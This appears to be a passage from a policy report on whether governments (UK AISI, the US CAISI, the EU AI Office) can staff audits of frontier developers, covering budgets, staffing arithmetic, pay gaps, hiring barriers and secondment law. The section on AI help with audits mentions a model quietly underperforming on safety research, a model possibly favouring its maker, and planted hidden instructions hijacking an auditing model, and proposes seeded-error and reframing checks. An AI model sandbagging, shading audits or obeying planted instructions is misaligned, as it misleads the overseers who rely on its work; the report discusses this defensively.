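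The $10 million is for CAISSI alone. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has its own AI research programme, and another programme supplies AI tools to the agency's staff, so a larger total for "AI at NIST" may not fund any more people to examine frontier developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make the centre permanent by law.

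| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | More than 100 technical, plus policy, operations and strategy teams | Six teams, which NIST describes as small |
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million), with £120 million more announced | $10 million |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Recent hiring | Advertised for researchers and engineers with a June deadline | No team hiring at the end of September |

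### The EU and newer institutes

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than either of these bodies. Its capacity for this work depends on how many of its safety staff could interpret a developer's training and productivity records. Its total headcount would be a poor measure of this because the office enforces a law that covers far more than frontier models.

Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also set up institutes, and Australia's opened in 2026. Australia's first round of recruitment, early that year, sought two senior leaders, research scientists, engineers and risk specialists. The scientists needed at least three years of empirical research and experience evaluating frontier systems. Such a team could learn to test models fairly quickly, but would struggle for several years to audit a developer on the other side of the world.

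American states may need evaluators too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines a California law that lets frontier developers design their own risk practices but gives public bodies the power to check what the developers disclose. It concludes that California will have to get better at evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

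### What these bodies have done on AI research by AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on this subject for some time, and one of its research areas is how capable AI systems are of conducting their own AI research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Models have improved far beyond that since.

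In their November letter, the institute's directors told the prime minister that developers increasingly use AI to build their next models. As a result, they wrote, the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They added that they were still highly uncertain where the current course would lead.

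The letter's most precise evidence is about cyberattacks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. In a year, tasks become 2^(12/8) = 2.8 times as long if the doubling time is eight months, and 2^(12/5) = 5.3 times as long if it is five.

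One would expect a large change like this if AI were speeding up research, but it would also appear if developers had bought more chips or trained their models harder on cybersecurity. The institute would need the developers' internal records to tell these explanations apart.

CAISI's Applied Systems team runs "uplift studies", which measure how much AI raises people's productivity across a range of tasks, and also checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure. The centre says it employs experienced measurement scientists. The British and American job advertisements don't ask for these skills. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to help measure how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks, but its examples were healthcare, energy and agriculture. Nobody seems to have asked the centre to measure this for AI research.

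Neither the institute's description of its work nor NIST's overview of the American centre mentions auditing a developer's internal productivity data. The agreements they describe mostly concern models. CAISI's memoranda with three frontier developers give it privileged access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and permission to break the usual terms of service while looking for security flaws. The terms described don't include access to staff surveys, time records or chip allocations. The centre also has separate agreements, with partners such as METR and several universities, that let it receive proprietary data to track how AI is spreading. A similar agreement with a developer could cover productivity records, if the developer agreed.

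It is less clear how much UK AISI can see. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how developers train and create the top models. Both could be true if companies explain their safety practices in some detail but not their training methods. Information about safety practices alone would be of little help in judging how much AI speeds up research.

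Access to models has also been unreliable. In April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, and it published results six days after the company announced the model. By September, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

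The British government now wants independent experts to be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and it has offered companies the institute's help with evaluating models. The institute is also due to publish details of proposed international standards. If those standards required developers to keep comparable records of staff time, experiments and chip use, later audits would be much quicker.

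### An illustrative staffing estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that a government audits five developers twice a year, and each audit takes four people three months. The audits would take 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 120 person-months a year, or ten people working on them full-time.

Besides doing audits, a real team would have to brief officials, negotiate access, improve its methods and learn about new models. If 60% of its time goes to audits, the government needs 10 / 0.6 ≈ 17 people. If 30% of them leave each year, meaning the average stay is a little over three years, the government must hire about five people a year to keep the team at that size.

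The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the estimate | Staff needed | Hires per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 5 |
| Three developers | 10 | 3 |
| Ten developers | 33 | 10 |
| Four audits a year of each developer | 33 | 10 |
| Each audit takes as much work as METR's | 9 | 3 |
| Each audit adds 22 in-depth project interviews | 25 | 7 or 8 |
| 40% of staff time goes to audits | 25 | 7 or 8 |
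| 80% of staff time goes to audits | 13 | 4 |
| 15% of staff leave each year | 17 | 2 or 3 |
| 50% of staff leave each year | 17 | 8 |
| Ten developers and four audits a year | 67 | 20 |

Of the estimate's assumptions, the amount of work per audit has the best evidence. METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or 6.3 person-months, roughly half the 12 in the estimate. A government might manage with that, especially on a second visit, when it already knows the company's records. But METR had studied AI and productivity for years before it started, and it had the company's cooperation. Its result was also too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold. The row with project interviews is based on Bodkin and colleagues' expectation that 22 comprehension audits will take two people about three months.

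The number of evaluators needed depends most on how many developers governments audit and how often, which is mostly a political choice. Two audits a year may already be too few if models are improving at twice their former pace.

The annual average also understates the number of evaluators needed when audits cluster. If the ten audits are spread evenly over the year, two or three are under way at any moment and ten people can handle them. But if all five developers announce new models in the same month and the government wants answers right away, it needs 20 people at once. A government could avoid this peak by auditing on a fixed timetable, regardless of when companies release models, but some of its findings would then be months old when it needed them.

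Seventeen people would be about a sixth of UK AISI's technical staff. The institute could move that many from other work, but it would then have to do less on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Few ministers would welcome that after an autumn in which hackers apparently used AI to attack the department that pays British pensions and benefits. The new money makes recruiting additional people more realistic.

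The same team would be too expensive for CAISI, the American centre. UK AISI's whole budget, including computing, grants and other staff, comes to about £660,000 a year for each technical employee. At that rate, 17 people would cost about £11 million ($15 million), more than CAISI's entire budget. The true cost would probably be lower, because audits need less computing power than model tests do, but even at half the British rate the team would use three-quarters of CAISI's budget.

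The centre might borrow some of the expertise from other agencies. It chairs a task force on testing AI for national security whose members include the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, so its staff could probably help to interpret a developer's chip records, although running a supercomputer takes different skills from deciding which experiments deserve time on it.

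The hardest people to find are those with recent frontier experience. A staff of 17 would need about four of them if each four-person team included one, and about eight if each included two. Their knowledge also goes out of date. If it stays useful for two years, the government would have to recruit two to four new specialists a year even if nobody resigned. They would have to come from several companies, since somebody who had just left Anthropic would have a conflict of interest in leading an audit of Anthropic.

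If the UK, the US and the EU each built such a team, they would need about 51 people in total to examine the same five companies, and the developers' staff would answer many of the same questions three times. Burnham has offered other countries the use of UK AISI's expertise, which could reduce the duplication. The most sensitive records would be harder to share, because a developer that reluctantly shows its training data to one government may refuse to let that government pass the details on.

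### Could AI do some of the work?

Government evaluators already automate a good deal of their testing. CAISI used language models to create thousands of realistic user files for a mock office system, then tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents working in it. It has also built a system that automatically searches for the most effective attacks. The UK AI Security Institute tests chatbots with thousands of machine-generated prompts. In October 2026 it introduced Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did, decide which parts to examine closely, and check their interpretations against the full transcript.

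In a speedup audit, AI could sort thousands of code changes, match them to experiments and look for gaps in the time records. It could help much less with interviews, disputes over access and the final judgement of how much of the speedup AI caused. Suppose that half of the 12 person-months is spent reading records and code, and that AI makes that half four times faster. The audit then takes 6 + 6/4 = 7.5 person-months, and the government needs about 10 people instead of 17. Most of the savings would be in the work of software engineers and statisticians. The audit would still need nearly as many people with frontier experience, because they mainly contribute judgement.

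The best tools, however, come from the companies under audit. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on safety research without saying so. Nobody has shown that this happens in audits, but an evaluator who asks a model to look for flaws in its maker's claims is giving it a fairly similar task.

Even a model that didn't favour its maker could overlook a tenth of the relevant records. The evaluators would be using it because they had no time to read everything, so they might never notice the omission. If they sent their questions to the developer's servers, the company could in principle find out what they suspected.

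Using a rival's model avoids that conflict but would send one developer's secrets to a competitor. Anthropic has already redacted evidence to keep it from competitors and would surely object. Evaluators could instead run an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on government computers. UK AISI has the hardware, with priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and CAISI found Chinese models considerably more vulnerable to hijacking by hidden instructions. Someone at the audited company could plant such instructions in the files the model has to read.

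A more practical safeguard is to test the model during the audit. Evaluators could hide known errors among the records and count how many the model finds. They could also give it the same files twice, calling the task a routine productivity study the first time and an audit of the model's maker the second, and compare the answers. A person would still have to read a random sample of the records in full. If these checks added one person-month to each audit, the government would need about 12 people rather than 10.

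## How far does government pay fall short, and what else deters researchers?

UK AISI and CAISI both advertise research jobs with salaries of up to just under $200,000 a year. By one estimate, the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. A gap that large must put off many researchers, but governments need only a handful with frontier experience, and a few people have already accepted the lower pay. Citizenship rules, security clearance and political upheaval keep others away regardless of salary.

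### What governments offer

The UK AI Security Institute published its newest pay figures in an advertisement for its Misuse Red Team, which closed to applications on 30 September 2026. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each consists of a base salary and a technical allowance, and the institute pays pension contributions only on the base salary.

| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution (28.97% of base) |
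| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

The allowance makes up the difference between the civil service base salary and the total the AI Security Institute wants to offer, so it falls when the base rises. For a post with a June deadline, the institute listed a level 7 base of £71,525. By September the base had risen by £3,080 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. An older advertisement, for a *Research Scientist* in a team that tracks AI progress, listed a base of £68,770 but the same total of £145,000. A higher base therefore gives these researchers no more cash. They gain only through the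 pension, and the rise since June is worth about £890 a year to someone at level 7.

The pension is also less generous than the percentage suggests. At level 7 it equals 15% of total pay and brings the package to about £167,000. A researcher planning to stay for two years would probably rather have the money now.

Few recruits are likely to start at £145,000. The institute expected to fill the June post at level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000. An exceptional candidate might start at level 5, which pays up to £115,000.

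In December 2025 CAISSI offered an AI research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed a range of $121,785 to $197,200 in February 2026. The British institute's maximum of £145,000 is almost the same, at about $193,000 at the exchange rate used earlier. Its minimum of £65,000 (about $87,000) is much lower than CAISSI's, though the CAISSI jobs were not entry-level.

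The top of the December range, $195,200, was also the 2025 ceiling of the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, agencies can add an annual bonus of up to 25% of salary and an award of up to $10,000, or more with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. Total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. Someone earning $195,200 could reach that limit with an ordinary bonus and award, so $250,600 is a better guide to the federal maximum than the advertised ranges.

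The EU AI Office uses the European Commission's general pay grades. It hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents in function group IV, the highest group for contract staff. Their pay depends on grade and experience, and the Commission has little room to match an offer from an AI company.

### What developers offer

Pay at the developers is harder to establish. Mahmood takes the $500,000 median from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. The figure is for software engineers, and senior researchers at frontier developers probably earn more. Mahmood also doesn't separate salary from equity (shares or rights to shares).

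The distinction matters because equity can be worth far more than salary and usually vests over several years, so employees who leave early lose the part they haven't yet earned. Mahmood reports that more than 80% of staff at the chip designer Nvidia have become millionaires, presumably in large part because its share price rose, and that Meta has reportedly offered recruits for its superintelligence team as much as $1.5 billion. Very few people get offers that large, and a government wouldn't need to compete for those people to staff an audit.

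Suppose the $500,000 consists of a $300,000 salary and $200,000 a year from an $800,000 equity grant that vests evenly over four years. A researcher who received the grant two years ago and left now for a two-year government job would give up the unvested half, $400,000, as well as the difference in salary.

| Government pay | Total over two years | Salary lost | Salary and equity lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
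| UK AISI, middle of level 4 (£90,000) | $240,000 | $360,000 | $760,000 |
| UK AISI, level 7 (£145,000) | $387,000 | $213,000 | $613,000 |
| CAISSI, top of the range ($197,200) | $394,000 | $206,000 | $606,000 |
| Federal limit on total pay ($250,600) | $501,000 | $99,000 | $499,000 |
| Vice president's salary (roughly $290,000) | $580,000 | $20,000 | $420,000 |

Congress has allowed NIST to pay a few experts up to the rate in the last row. That rate would almost close the salary gap, but the researcher would still be $420,000 worse off. Neither government can realistically offer a salary that makes up for the lost equity.

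The result depends heavily on the share price. If the shares have doubled in value since the developer granted them, the unvested half is worth $800,000 and the researcher loses about $1 million by joining CAISSI. If they have halved, the loss is about $406,000. The comparison excludes tax, pensions, the cost of living and any new shares the developer would have granted in those two years. It also assumes the researcher keeps the vested shares, although conflict-of-interest rules may force a sale.

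Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives its staff a strong reason to stay until they can sell theirs. Afterwards, some of them will have enough money to accept a government salary for a few years. A government might therefore have more success recruiting them a year after the public sale than just before it.

The earlier estimate of 17 staff included about four with recent frontier experience. At CAISSI's top rate, covering their entire loss of pay would cost 4 × $606,000 / 2 ≈ $1.2 million a year. That is 12% of a $10 million budget, and a similar sum would be less than 2% of UK AISI's. The main obstacles are legal limits on pay and the awkwardness of paying one official several times as much as another.

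### Ways to pay more and hire faster

UK AISI has already left the Digital, Data and Technology framework, the standard pay scheme for government technologists, on the grounds that its roles require deep technical expertise in frontier AI. The exemption lets it offer allowances almost as large as the base salary. But its total pay for each level was the same in all three advertisements, so it isn't rising with the market.

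American agencies have more separate tools, including direct-hire authority, which lets an agency choose a suitable applicant without ranking everyone or giving preference to military veterans. Agencies can use it where candidates are severely scarce or the need is critical, and the Office of Personnel Management has approved it for technical AI jobs through 2028. CAISI used it to recruit for its Frontier Assessment team. But direct-hire authority doesn't raise pay, and Mahmood thinks attracting suitable candidates is harder than selecting them.

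NIST also has a little-known power to pay more. The U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* section lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals to the agency and pay them as much as the vice president earns. CAISI's advertised ranges stop more than $90,000 below that salary. The 15 places are for all of NIST, which has many other uses for such people, but four to eight places would cover the frontier specialists in a 17-person audit team. The power will expire in August 2027 unless Congress renews it.

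*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan's office published in June, would have gone further by removing both the limit of 15 and the expiry date, and by giving CAISSI its own power to pay technical experts up to the same rate. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this as pay "above the GS [General Schedule] scale". The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) puts the centre's current appropriation at $15 million, while other sources put it at $10 million.

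However, the part of the draft that establishes CAISSI would have expired three years after becoming law. A researcher who gave up unvested equity for the higher salary could not have counted on the centre lasting longer than that.

Jay Obernolte introduced the next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July without the special pay. In place of CAISSI, the bill has a new under secretary for AI security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license private auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the bill gave this official no special hiring authority and authorised no budget, although several sets of regulations would be due within 180 days. The office would have had to recruit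 quickly at ordinary federal pay.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other bills have appeared. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would need the most technical staff because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces the plan but doesn't mention how the government would pay these evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers in all three bills but doesn't discuss pay either. It is therefore unclear whether the newest texts keep the special pay, which matters particularly for the SAFE AI Act. Most of that act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which is enough time to recruit a team if the government can make attractive offers from the start.

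Congress could also expand the authority to hire critical technical experts, which a section of one Senate bill addresses. Mahmood proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules, as the Pentagon can already do with other experts. He also notes that the Office of Personnel Management could let certain AI jobs exceed the limit on total pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends retention bonuses and the pay scales for senior scientists, as part of expanding the American centre to between 80 and 150 technical staff. Retention bonuses would suit an audit team particularly well, since much of an evaluator's value comes from knowing a developer's records from the previous visit.

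### Does pay decide the matter?

Pay doesn't decide where every researcher works. UK AISI's technical staff, on the pay described above, include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Collin Burns, CAISI's director for a few days in April, was also willing to work for the government after Anthropic, and he didn't leave for a better offer.

Some attractions of the work are hard to find at a developer. UK AISI's staff can test unreleased models from several companies, while a developer's researchers mostly see their employer's models. The team that studies the reliability of tests also has access to reasoning traces from several companies' models, which are the text a model writes while working through a problem. The institute promises plenty of computing power and the freedom to pursue research without pressure to build a product. It also offers direct influence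 on how governments handle AI, which matters to people who think the technology is dangerous.

There seem to be many such people. If 1% of the 1,134 first signatories of the open letter on pacing AI development were willing to spend two years in government, that would be 11 people, more than the four to eight frontier specialists one country's team would need. Many of the signatories probably have no experience of large training runs, and signing a letter is much easier than giving up $600,000. But a government needs to attract only a few researchers, and they can be atypical.

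Federal technology work in general also attracts many people. The U.S. Tech Force, a programme announced in December 2025 that places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest for its 1,000 places in its first month, according to Mahmood. But expressing interest takes much less commitment than applying, and few of these people are likely to have worked on frontier models.

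The case that pay is the deciding factor rests mostly on the size of the gap. A researcher with a family and a mortgage could plausibly turn down a job that paid several hundred thousand dollars less. Vacancies and departures are weaker evidence. NIST declared a "severe shortage of candidates" when it used direct-hire authority, but such a shortage is a legal condition for using that authority, and NIST didn't say how many qualified people had applied or turned down an offer. By the end of September none of CAISSI's teams was hiring, so any shortage of staff there wasn't simply due to candidates rejecting its pay.

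The best-known departures don't tell us much about pay either. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* says that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had both recently left CAISSI, which it describes as sidelined and short of resources and talent, but it gives no reason for either exit. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led research at OpenAI, could surely have earned more elsewhere all along. For someone like him, the centre's sidelining may be a stronger reason to leave than the salary.

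Neither institute appears to publish the figures needed to settle the question. The most useful would be the share of offers accepted at each level, the reasons candidates give for refusing, and how long former developer staff stay compared with their colleagues. It would also help to know where people go when they leave. If most of UK AISI's leavers joined frontier developers, pay would be a likely explanation, but steady departures to universities and nonprofits would suggest a different problem. Some former developer staff have accepted offers, but without knowing how many others refused, nobody can say how rare that is.

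My reading of this evidence would be different for the two kinds of specialist an audit needs.

Economists and statisticians give up less by joining a government, and both institutes can probably hire them at current pay. Pay is likely to rule out most candidates who have recently run large experiments, so the job itself has to attract enough of the rest.

### Barriers that money doesn't remove

Citizenship rules also narrow the pool of candidates. CAISI required US citizenship for its research scientist post, which excludes the many researchers at American developers who are not citizens. The EU AI Office generally recruits only EU citizens. UK AISI encourages people to apply even if they don't meet the standard nationality rules, because it may be able to hire applicants of any nationality.

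Security clearance further reduces the number of eligible candidates. Everyone who joins UK AISI's Misuse Red Team must pass a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, the basic check for government staff. The institute also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. The older post in the team that tracks AI progress, which is closer to a speedup audit, had stricter rules. Candidates needed Security Clearance, which requires at least two years' residence in the UK, and had to be willing to undergo Developed Vetting, a more intrusive investigation. A researcher arriving from an AI developer in San Francisco would not meet the residence requirement, and after two years in Britain much of their inside knowledge would be out of date.

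CAISI required applicants for a post on its cyber team to already hold a TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top secret intelligence. Hardly anyone who has spent a career at an AI company would have one. The Frontier Assessment notice had no such requirement, and an audit of research productivity shouldn't need one, because the records involved are trade secrets rather than classified information. A confidentiality agreement and a secure room at the company would protect most of them. A government could require clearance only for the few evaluators who have to combine a developer's records with intelligence.

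Slow hiring is especially harmful for this work because recruits' inside knowledge goes out of date. If that knowledge stays useful for two years, a six-month hiring process uses up a quarter of that time. UK AISI's candidates can face up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. CAISI's direct-hire authority removes some of the paperwork, but its December notice was open for only 25 days, most of them just before or during the holidays. A centre that advertises briefly and then stops hiring for months will miss people who become available in between.

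Location matters less than it once did. CAISI offered its December post in either Washington or San Francisco, so a researcher could leave a developer without moving, although the advertised salary range was the same for both cities. UK AISI is based in London, where Google DeepMind also has its headquarters, so it could probably recruit from DeepMind more easily than from Anthropic or OpenAI. The institute sometimes lets staff work from government offices in six other British cities, and its June post required three days a week in person.

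Political insecurity is a bigger problem, particularly in the United States. Recruits to the Frontier Assessment team may have to serve a one-year trial period. Their employment then ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them on "advances the public interest", and it may consider its own needs and interests as well as their performance. CAISI can extend an appointment for up to four years without a new competition. After what happened to Burns, a researcher from an AI developer might reasonably wonder whether they could lose the job because of a past employer. The Federation of American Scientists has also called the centre's funding precarious and cited reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling".

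Britain has had upheaval too, but UK AISI's staff don't seem to face the same risk that officials will remove them because of where they used to work. A cautious candidate may value that more than an extra £10,000 a year.

Researchers also care about publishing, since their reputation and next job depend on it. UK AISI offers opportunities to publish, and its Misuse Red Team has published on subjects from automated attacks to data poisoning. CAISI listed research publications and blog posts among the duties of its applied systems researchers. It later stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, so a candidate would have good reason to ask whether the job still includes publishing.

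A speedup audit would offer less freedom to publish than either job description suggests. Its best evidence is company secrets, and METR's experience at Anthropic shows how much a developer may redact. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred CAISSI from publishing information that a company shared with it unless the company agreed. An evaluator might do excellent work for a year and be able to publish almost none of it. Governments could partly compensate by letting staff publish their methods and results on invented or anonymised data.

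Two smaller requirements could also discourage some applicants. CAISI's recruits must pass a drug test, which may put off people in California, where cannabis is legal under state but not federal law. They must also file a confidential report on their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards.

### Is high technical pay unfair to other officials?

Colleagues who don't receive the British allowance might object to it. A level 7 researcher at UK AISI receives £145,000, while an official with the same base salary and no allowance receives £74,605. That official may work just as hard and have more responsibility, perhaps for advising ministers on how to respond to an audit's findings. They may also resent the implication that experience of government is worth less than experience of AI.

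The usual reply is that pay has to reflect what people could earn elsewhere, or the government won't get the skills. An evaluator who takes £145,000 may still be giving up hundreds of thousands of pounds, while the policy official would probably lose much less by staying. Keeping the allowance separate from base salary also limits the unfairness, because the two officials get the same employer's pension contribution and the government can withdraw or reduce the allowance for future recruits if the skill becomes less scarce.

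This reply is convincing for the few specialists a government cannot otherwise recruit. It is less convincing within an audit team, where a statistician who finds that a developer surveyed only its most enthusiastic staff may contribute more to the result than the former insider, yet earn far less. The June draft would have created similar pay gaps between departments. The Labor Department could have hired up to 20 AI experts at GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule, while CAISSI could have paid its experts nearly $100,000 more.

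A government could reduce the resentment by reserving the highest pay for fixed-term posts of two or three years that require recent experience of large training runs, and by publishing the reason. In a 17-person team, that would cover four to eight people. Offering the highest pay to all 17 would cost much more, and most of the extra money would go to people the government could have hired anyway.

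## Can governments borrow staff from the developers they audit?

A government can borrow researchers from frontier developers, which would avoid much of the pay gap because the researchers keep their jobs and often their unvested shares. But no frontier developer appears to have publicly lent anyone to an AI safety institute. Borrowed researchers' ties to their employer would also make them poor judges of any developer's claims, and American laws on exchanges with companies keep them away from the trade secrets an audit has to examine. Developers' staff would be more useful for teaching government evaluators how frontier research works.

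### How a secondment works

In a secondment, a researcher stays employed by the developer but works for the government for a fixed period, often between three months and two years. The developer may keep paying the salary, with or without reimbursement. In a similar arrangement, the researcher takes unpaid leave from the developer and the government pays them as a temporary official.

The government normally directs the work of borrowed staff, but the agreement has to make this clear, because a developer that shared supervision could recall someone who asked awkward questions. The agreement should also specify who owns the results. Technology companies' employment contracts commonly give the employer rights over what its staff create, so a developer might otherwise have a claim to audit methods its researcher helped write.

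The biggest difference for the researcher is usually the equity. In the earlier example of two years at CAISSI's top advertised salary, a researcher who took unpaid leave while their shares kept vesting would lose $206,000, compared with $606,000 if they resigned. If the developer also kept paying their salary, they might lose only the new shares they would have been granted in those years. Most agreements also give the researcher a right to return to the old job or a similar one, which makes the move much less risky but means they expect to work for the developer again.

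### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI accepts secondees in principle. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, and the advertisement with the June deadline both note that secondees' benefits may differ from those of employees. Neither states who pays, how long a secondment lasts or whether a frontier developer's staff may apply.

Other British schemes have clearer terms. C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) advertised secondments into DSIT, the department that then housed UK AISI. Fellows needed a UK employer and a contract that outlasted the fellowship. The scheme reimbursed salary costs up to £85,000 a year, or about $113,000. A developer paying the $300,000 salary in the earlier example would have had to cover the other $187,000, and a government might reasonably ask why the developer was willing to do so.

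The British prime minister's office has offered engineers secondments of 6 to 12 months, fully funded by the government. Imperial College London's *Secondment Opportunities in No10 Downing Street for Research Staff* says candidates went from a first phone call to an interview within three weeks. This speed is encouraging for a government that wants researchers before their knowledge goes out of date, but the posts were for improving public services, not auditing companies.

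The European Commission borrows staff mainly as seconded national experts. Their home employer, normally a public administration in a member state, keeps paying their salary, and the Commission pays them an allowance. A national AI institute could lend the EU AI Office an evaluator this way, but a frontier developer could not. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate general-purpose models. These experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or models, which excludes anyone on a developer's payroll.

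### The American routes

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is the main American law for borrowing staff from outside the federal government, but it doesn't cover companies. The regulations, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, limit it to state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres, and nonprofits whose main functions include offering advice, research or similar services to governments or universities. METR might qualify as one of these nonprofits if a federal agency certified it.

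Assignments last up to two years and can be extended for two more. The borrowing agency can pay all, some or none of the costs, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). A borrowed evaluator may lead a project but may not rate or discipline federal staff. The assignment ends immediately if the evaluator leaves their home employer. OPM believes agencies underuse the programme, but GAO, Congress's auditor, has found that OPM lacks complete data on how they use it.

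Congress has created separate exchanges for company staff. The first, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, let federal agencies borrow specialists in information technology management, but no assignment could begin after December 2007. It barred the specialists from access to trade secrets and other nonpublic information "of commercial value" to their home company, a restriction Congress repeated in later exchanges.

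The Defense Department has a permanent program for exchanging staff with companies. According to the department's *Information Paper* (2025), the company keeps paying the employee it lends, and assignments last from three months to two years, renewable up to four. Borrowed employees may not do "inherently governmental" work, which broadly means making decisions that only officials should make. The department also has a smaller exchange for cyber and information technology staff, which is limited to 50 people at a time and cannot begin new assignments after 31 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

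The intelligence agencies have more freedom. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, describes an exchange that can last up to five years and allows inherently governmental work if the head of the agency requests it in writing. The bar on trade secrets still applies. Neither the defence exchange nor the intelligence exchange covers the Commerce Department, where CAISI is based.

CAISSI might instead host a company researcher as a guest. In a December 2025 announcement, CAISI, as the centre was then called, listed guest researcher arrangements among the ways to work with it. Guest researchers at NIST usually stay on someone else's payroll. CAISI didn't say in the announcement whether developers' staff were eligible or what information they could see.

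The centre could also appoint a researcher as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days in any 365-day period. Three months of full-time work is about 65 days, so one person could join two three-month audits a year. The researcher's company could keep paying them, because the federal ban on outside pay exempts special government employees. In 1986 the Justice Department considered a similar exchange, in which companies nominated and paid executives who served for a year in otherwise unpaid government posts.

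### The ban on outside pay

Section 209 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 209) prohibits anyone but the government from paying ordinary federal employees for their government work. Both the payer and the recipient can go to prison. Until this year, it was unclear whether the ban applied to shares that vest while a company's employee is on leave to work in government.

The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded in March that such vesting is generally legal if the company granted the shares earlier, for work at the company. The test is whether the payment is intentionally and directly linked to the government service. In the department's example, the shares would have vested on the same schedule if the employee had taken leave for another reason, so the department found no such link.

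The company must not treat government service as a special case. If it keeps paying health insurance for employees in government but not for those on comparable leave, that could be illegal. It should also make any discretionary share grants before it nominates people for government posts, because new shares granted during the government job could count as pay for it.

The opinion fits an audit badly. The department wrote it about the US Tech Force and assumed a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers, and an employee who worked on discrete technology projects, made no policy and stayed out of anything affecting the company. It did not consider the complications of start-up shares. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and CAISI deals with only a few frontier developers. The department suggested that a company with unusually close ties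 to an agency might be prudent to refuse employees leave to work there, though the law did not require it.

| Route | Open to frontier developers' staff? | Who pays | Main difficulty for an audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI secondment | Unclear | Unclear | Few published terms |
| EU seconded national expert | No | Home employer, plus an allowance | Mostly limited to public bodies |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No | Negotiable | Few eligible lenders have frontier experience |
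| US defence exchange | Yes | Company | No access to valuable trade secrets |
| NIST guest researcher | Unclear | Usually the home employer | Access to secrets unclear |
| US special government employee | Yes | Government or company | Limited to 130 days a year |
| Unpaid leave, as in the Tech Force | Yes | Government, while old shares vest | Must stay out of the company's affairs |

### The nearest real cases

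There is no documented case of a developer lending staff to an AI safety institute, though a loan might have happened without publicity. The former developer staff known to have worked at these institutes, such as Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung at UK AISI, joined as employees. UK AISI also works directly with developers' safety teams and contributes to reviews of their safety arguments, but this doesn't require anyone to change employers, even temporarily.

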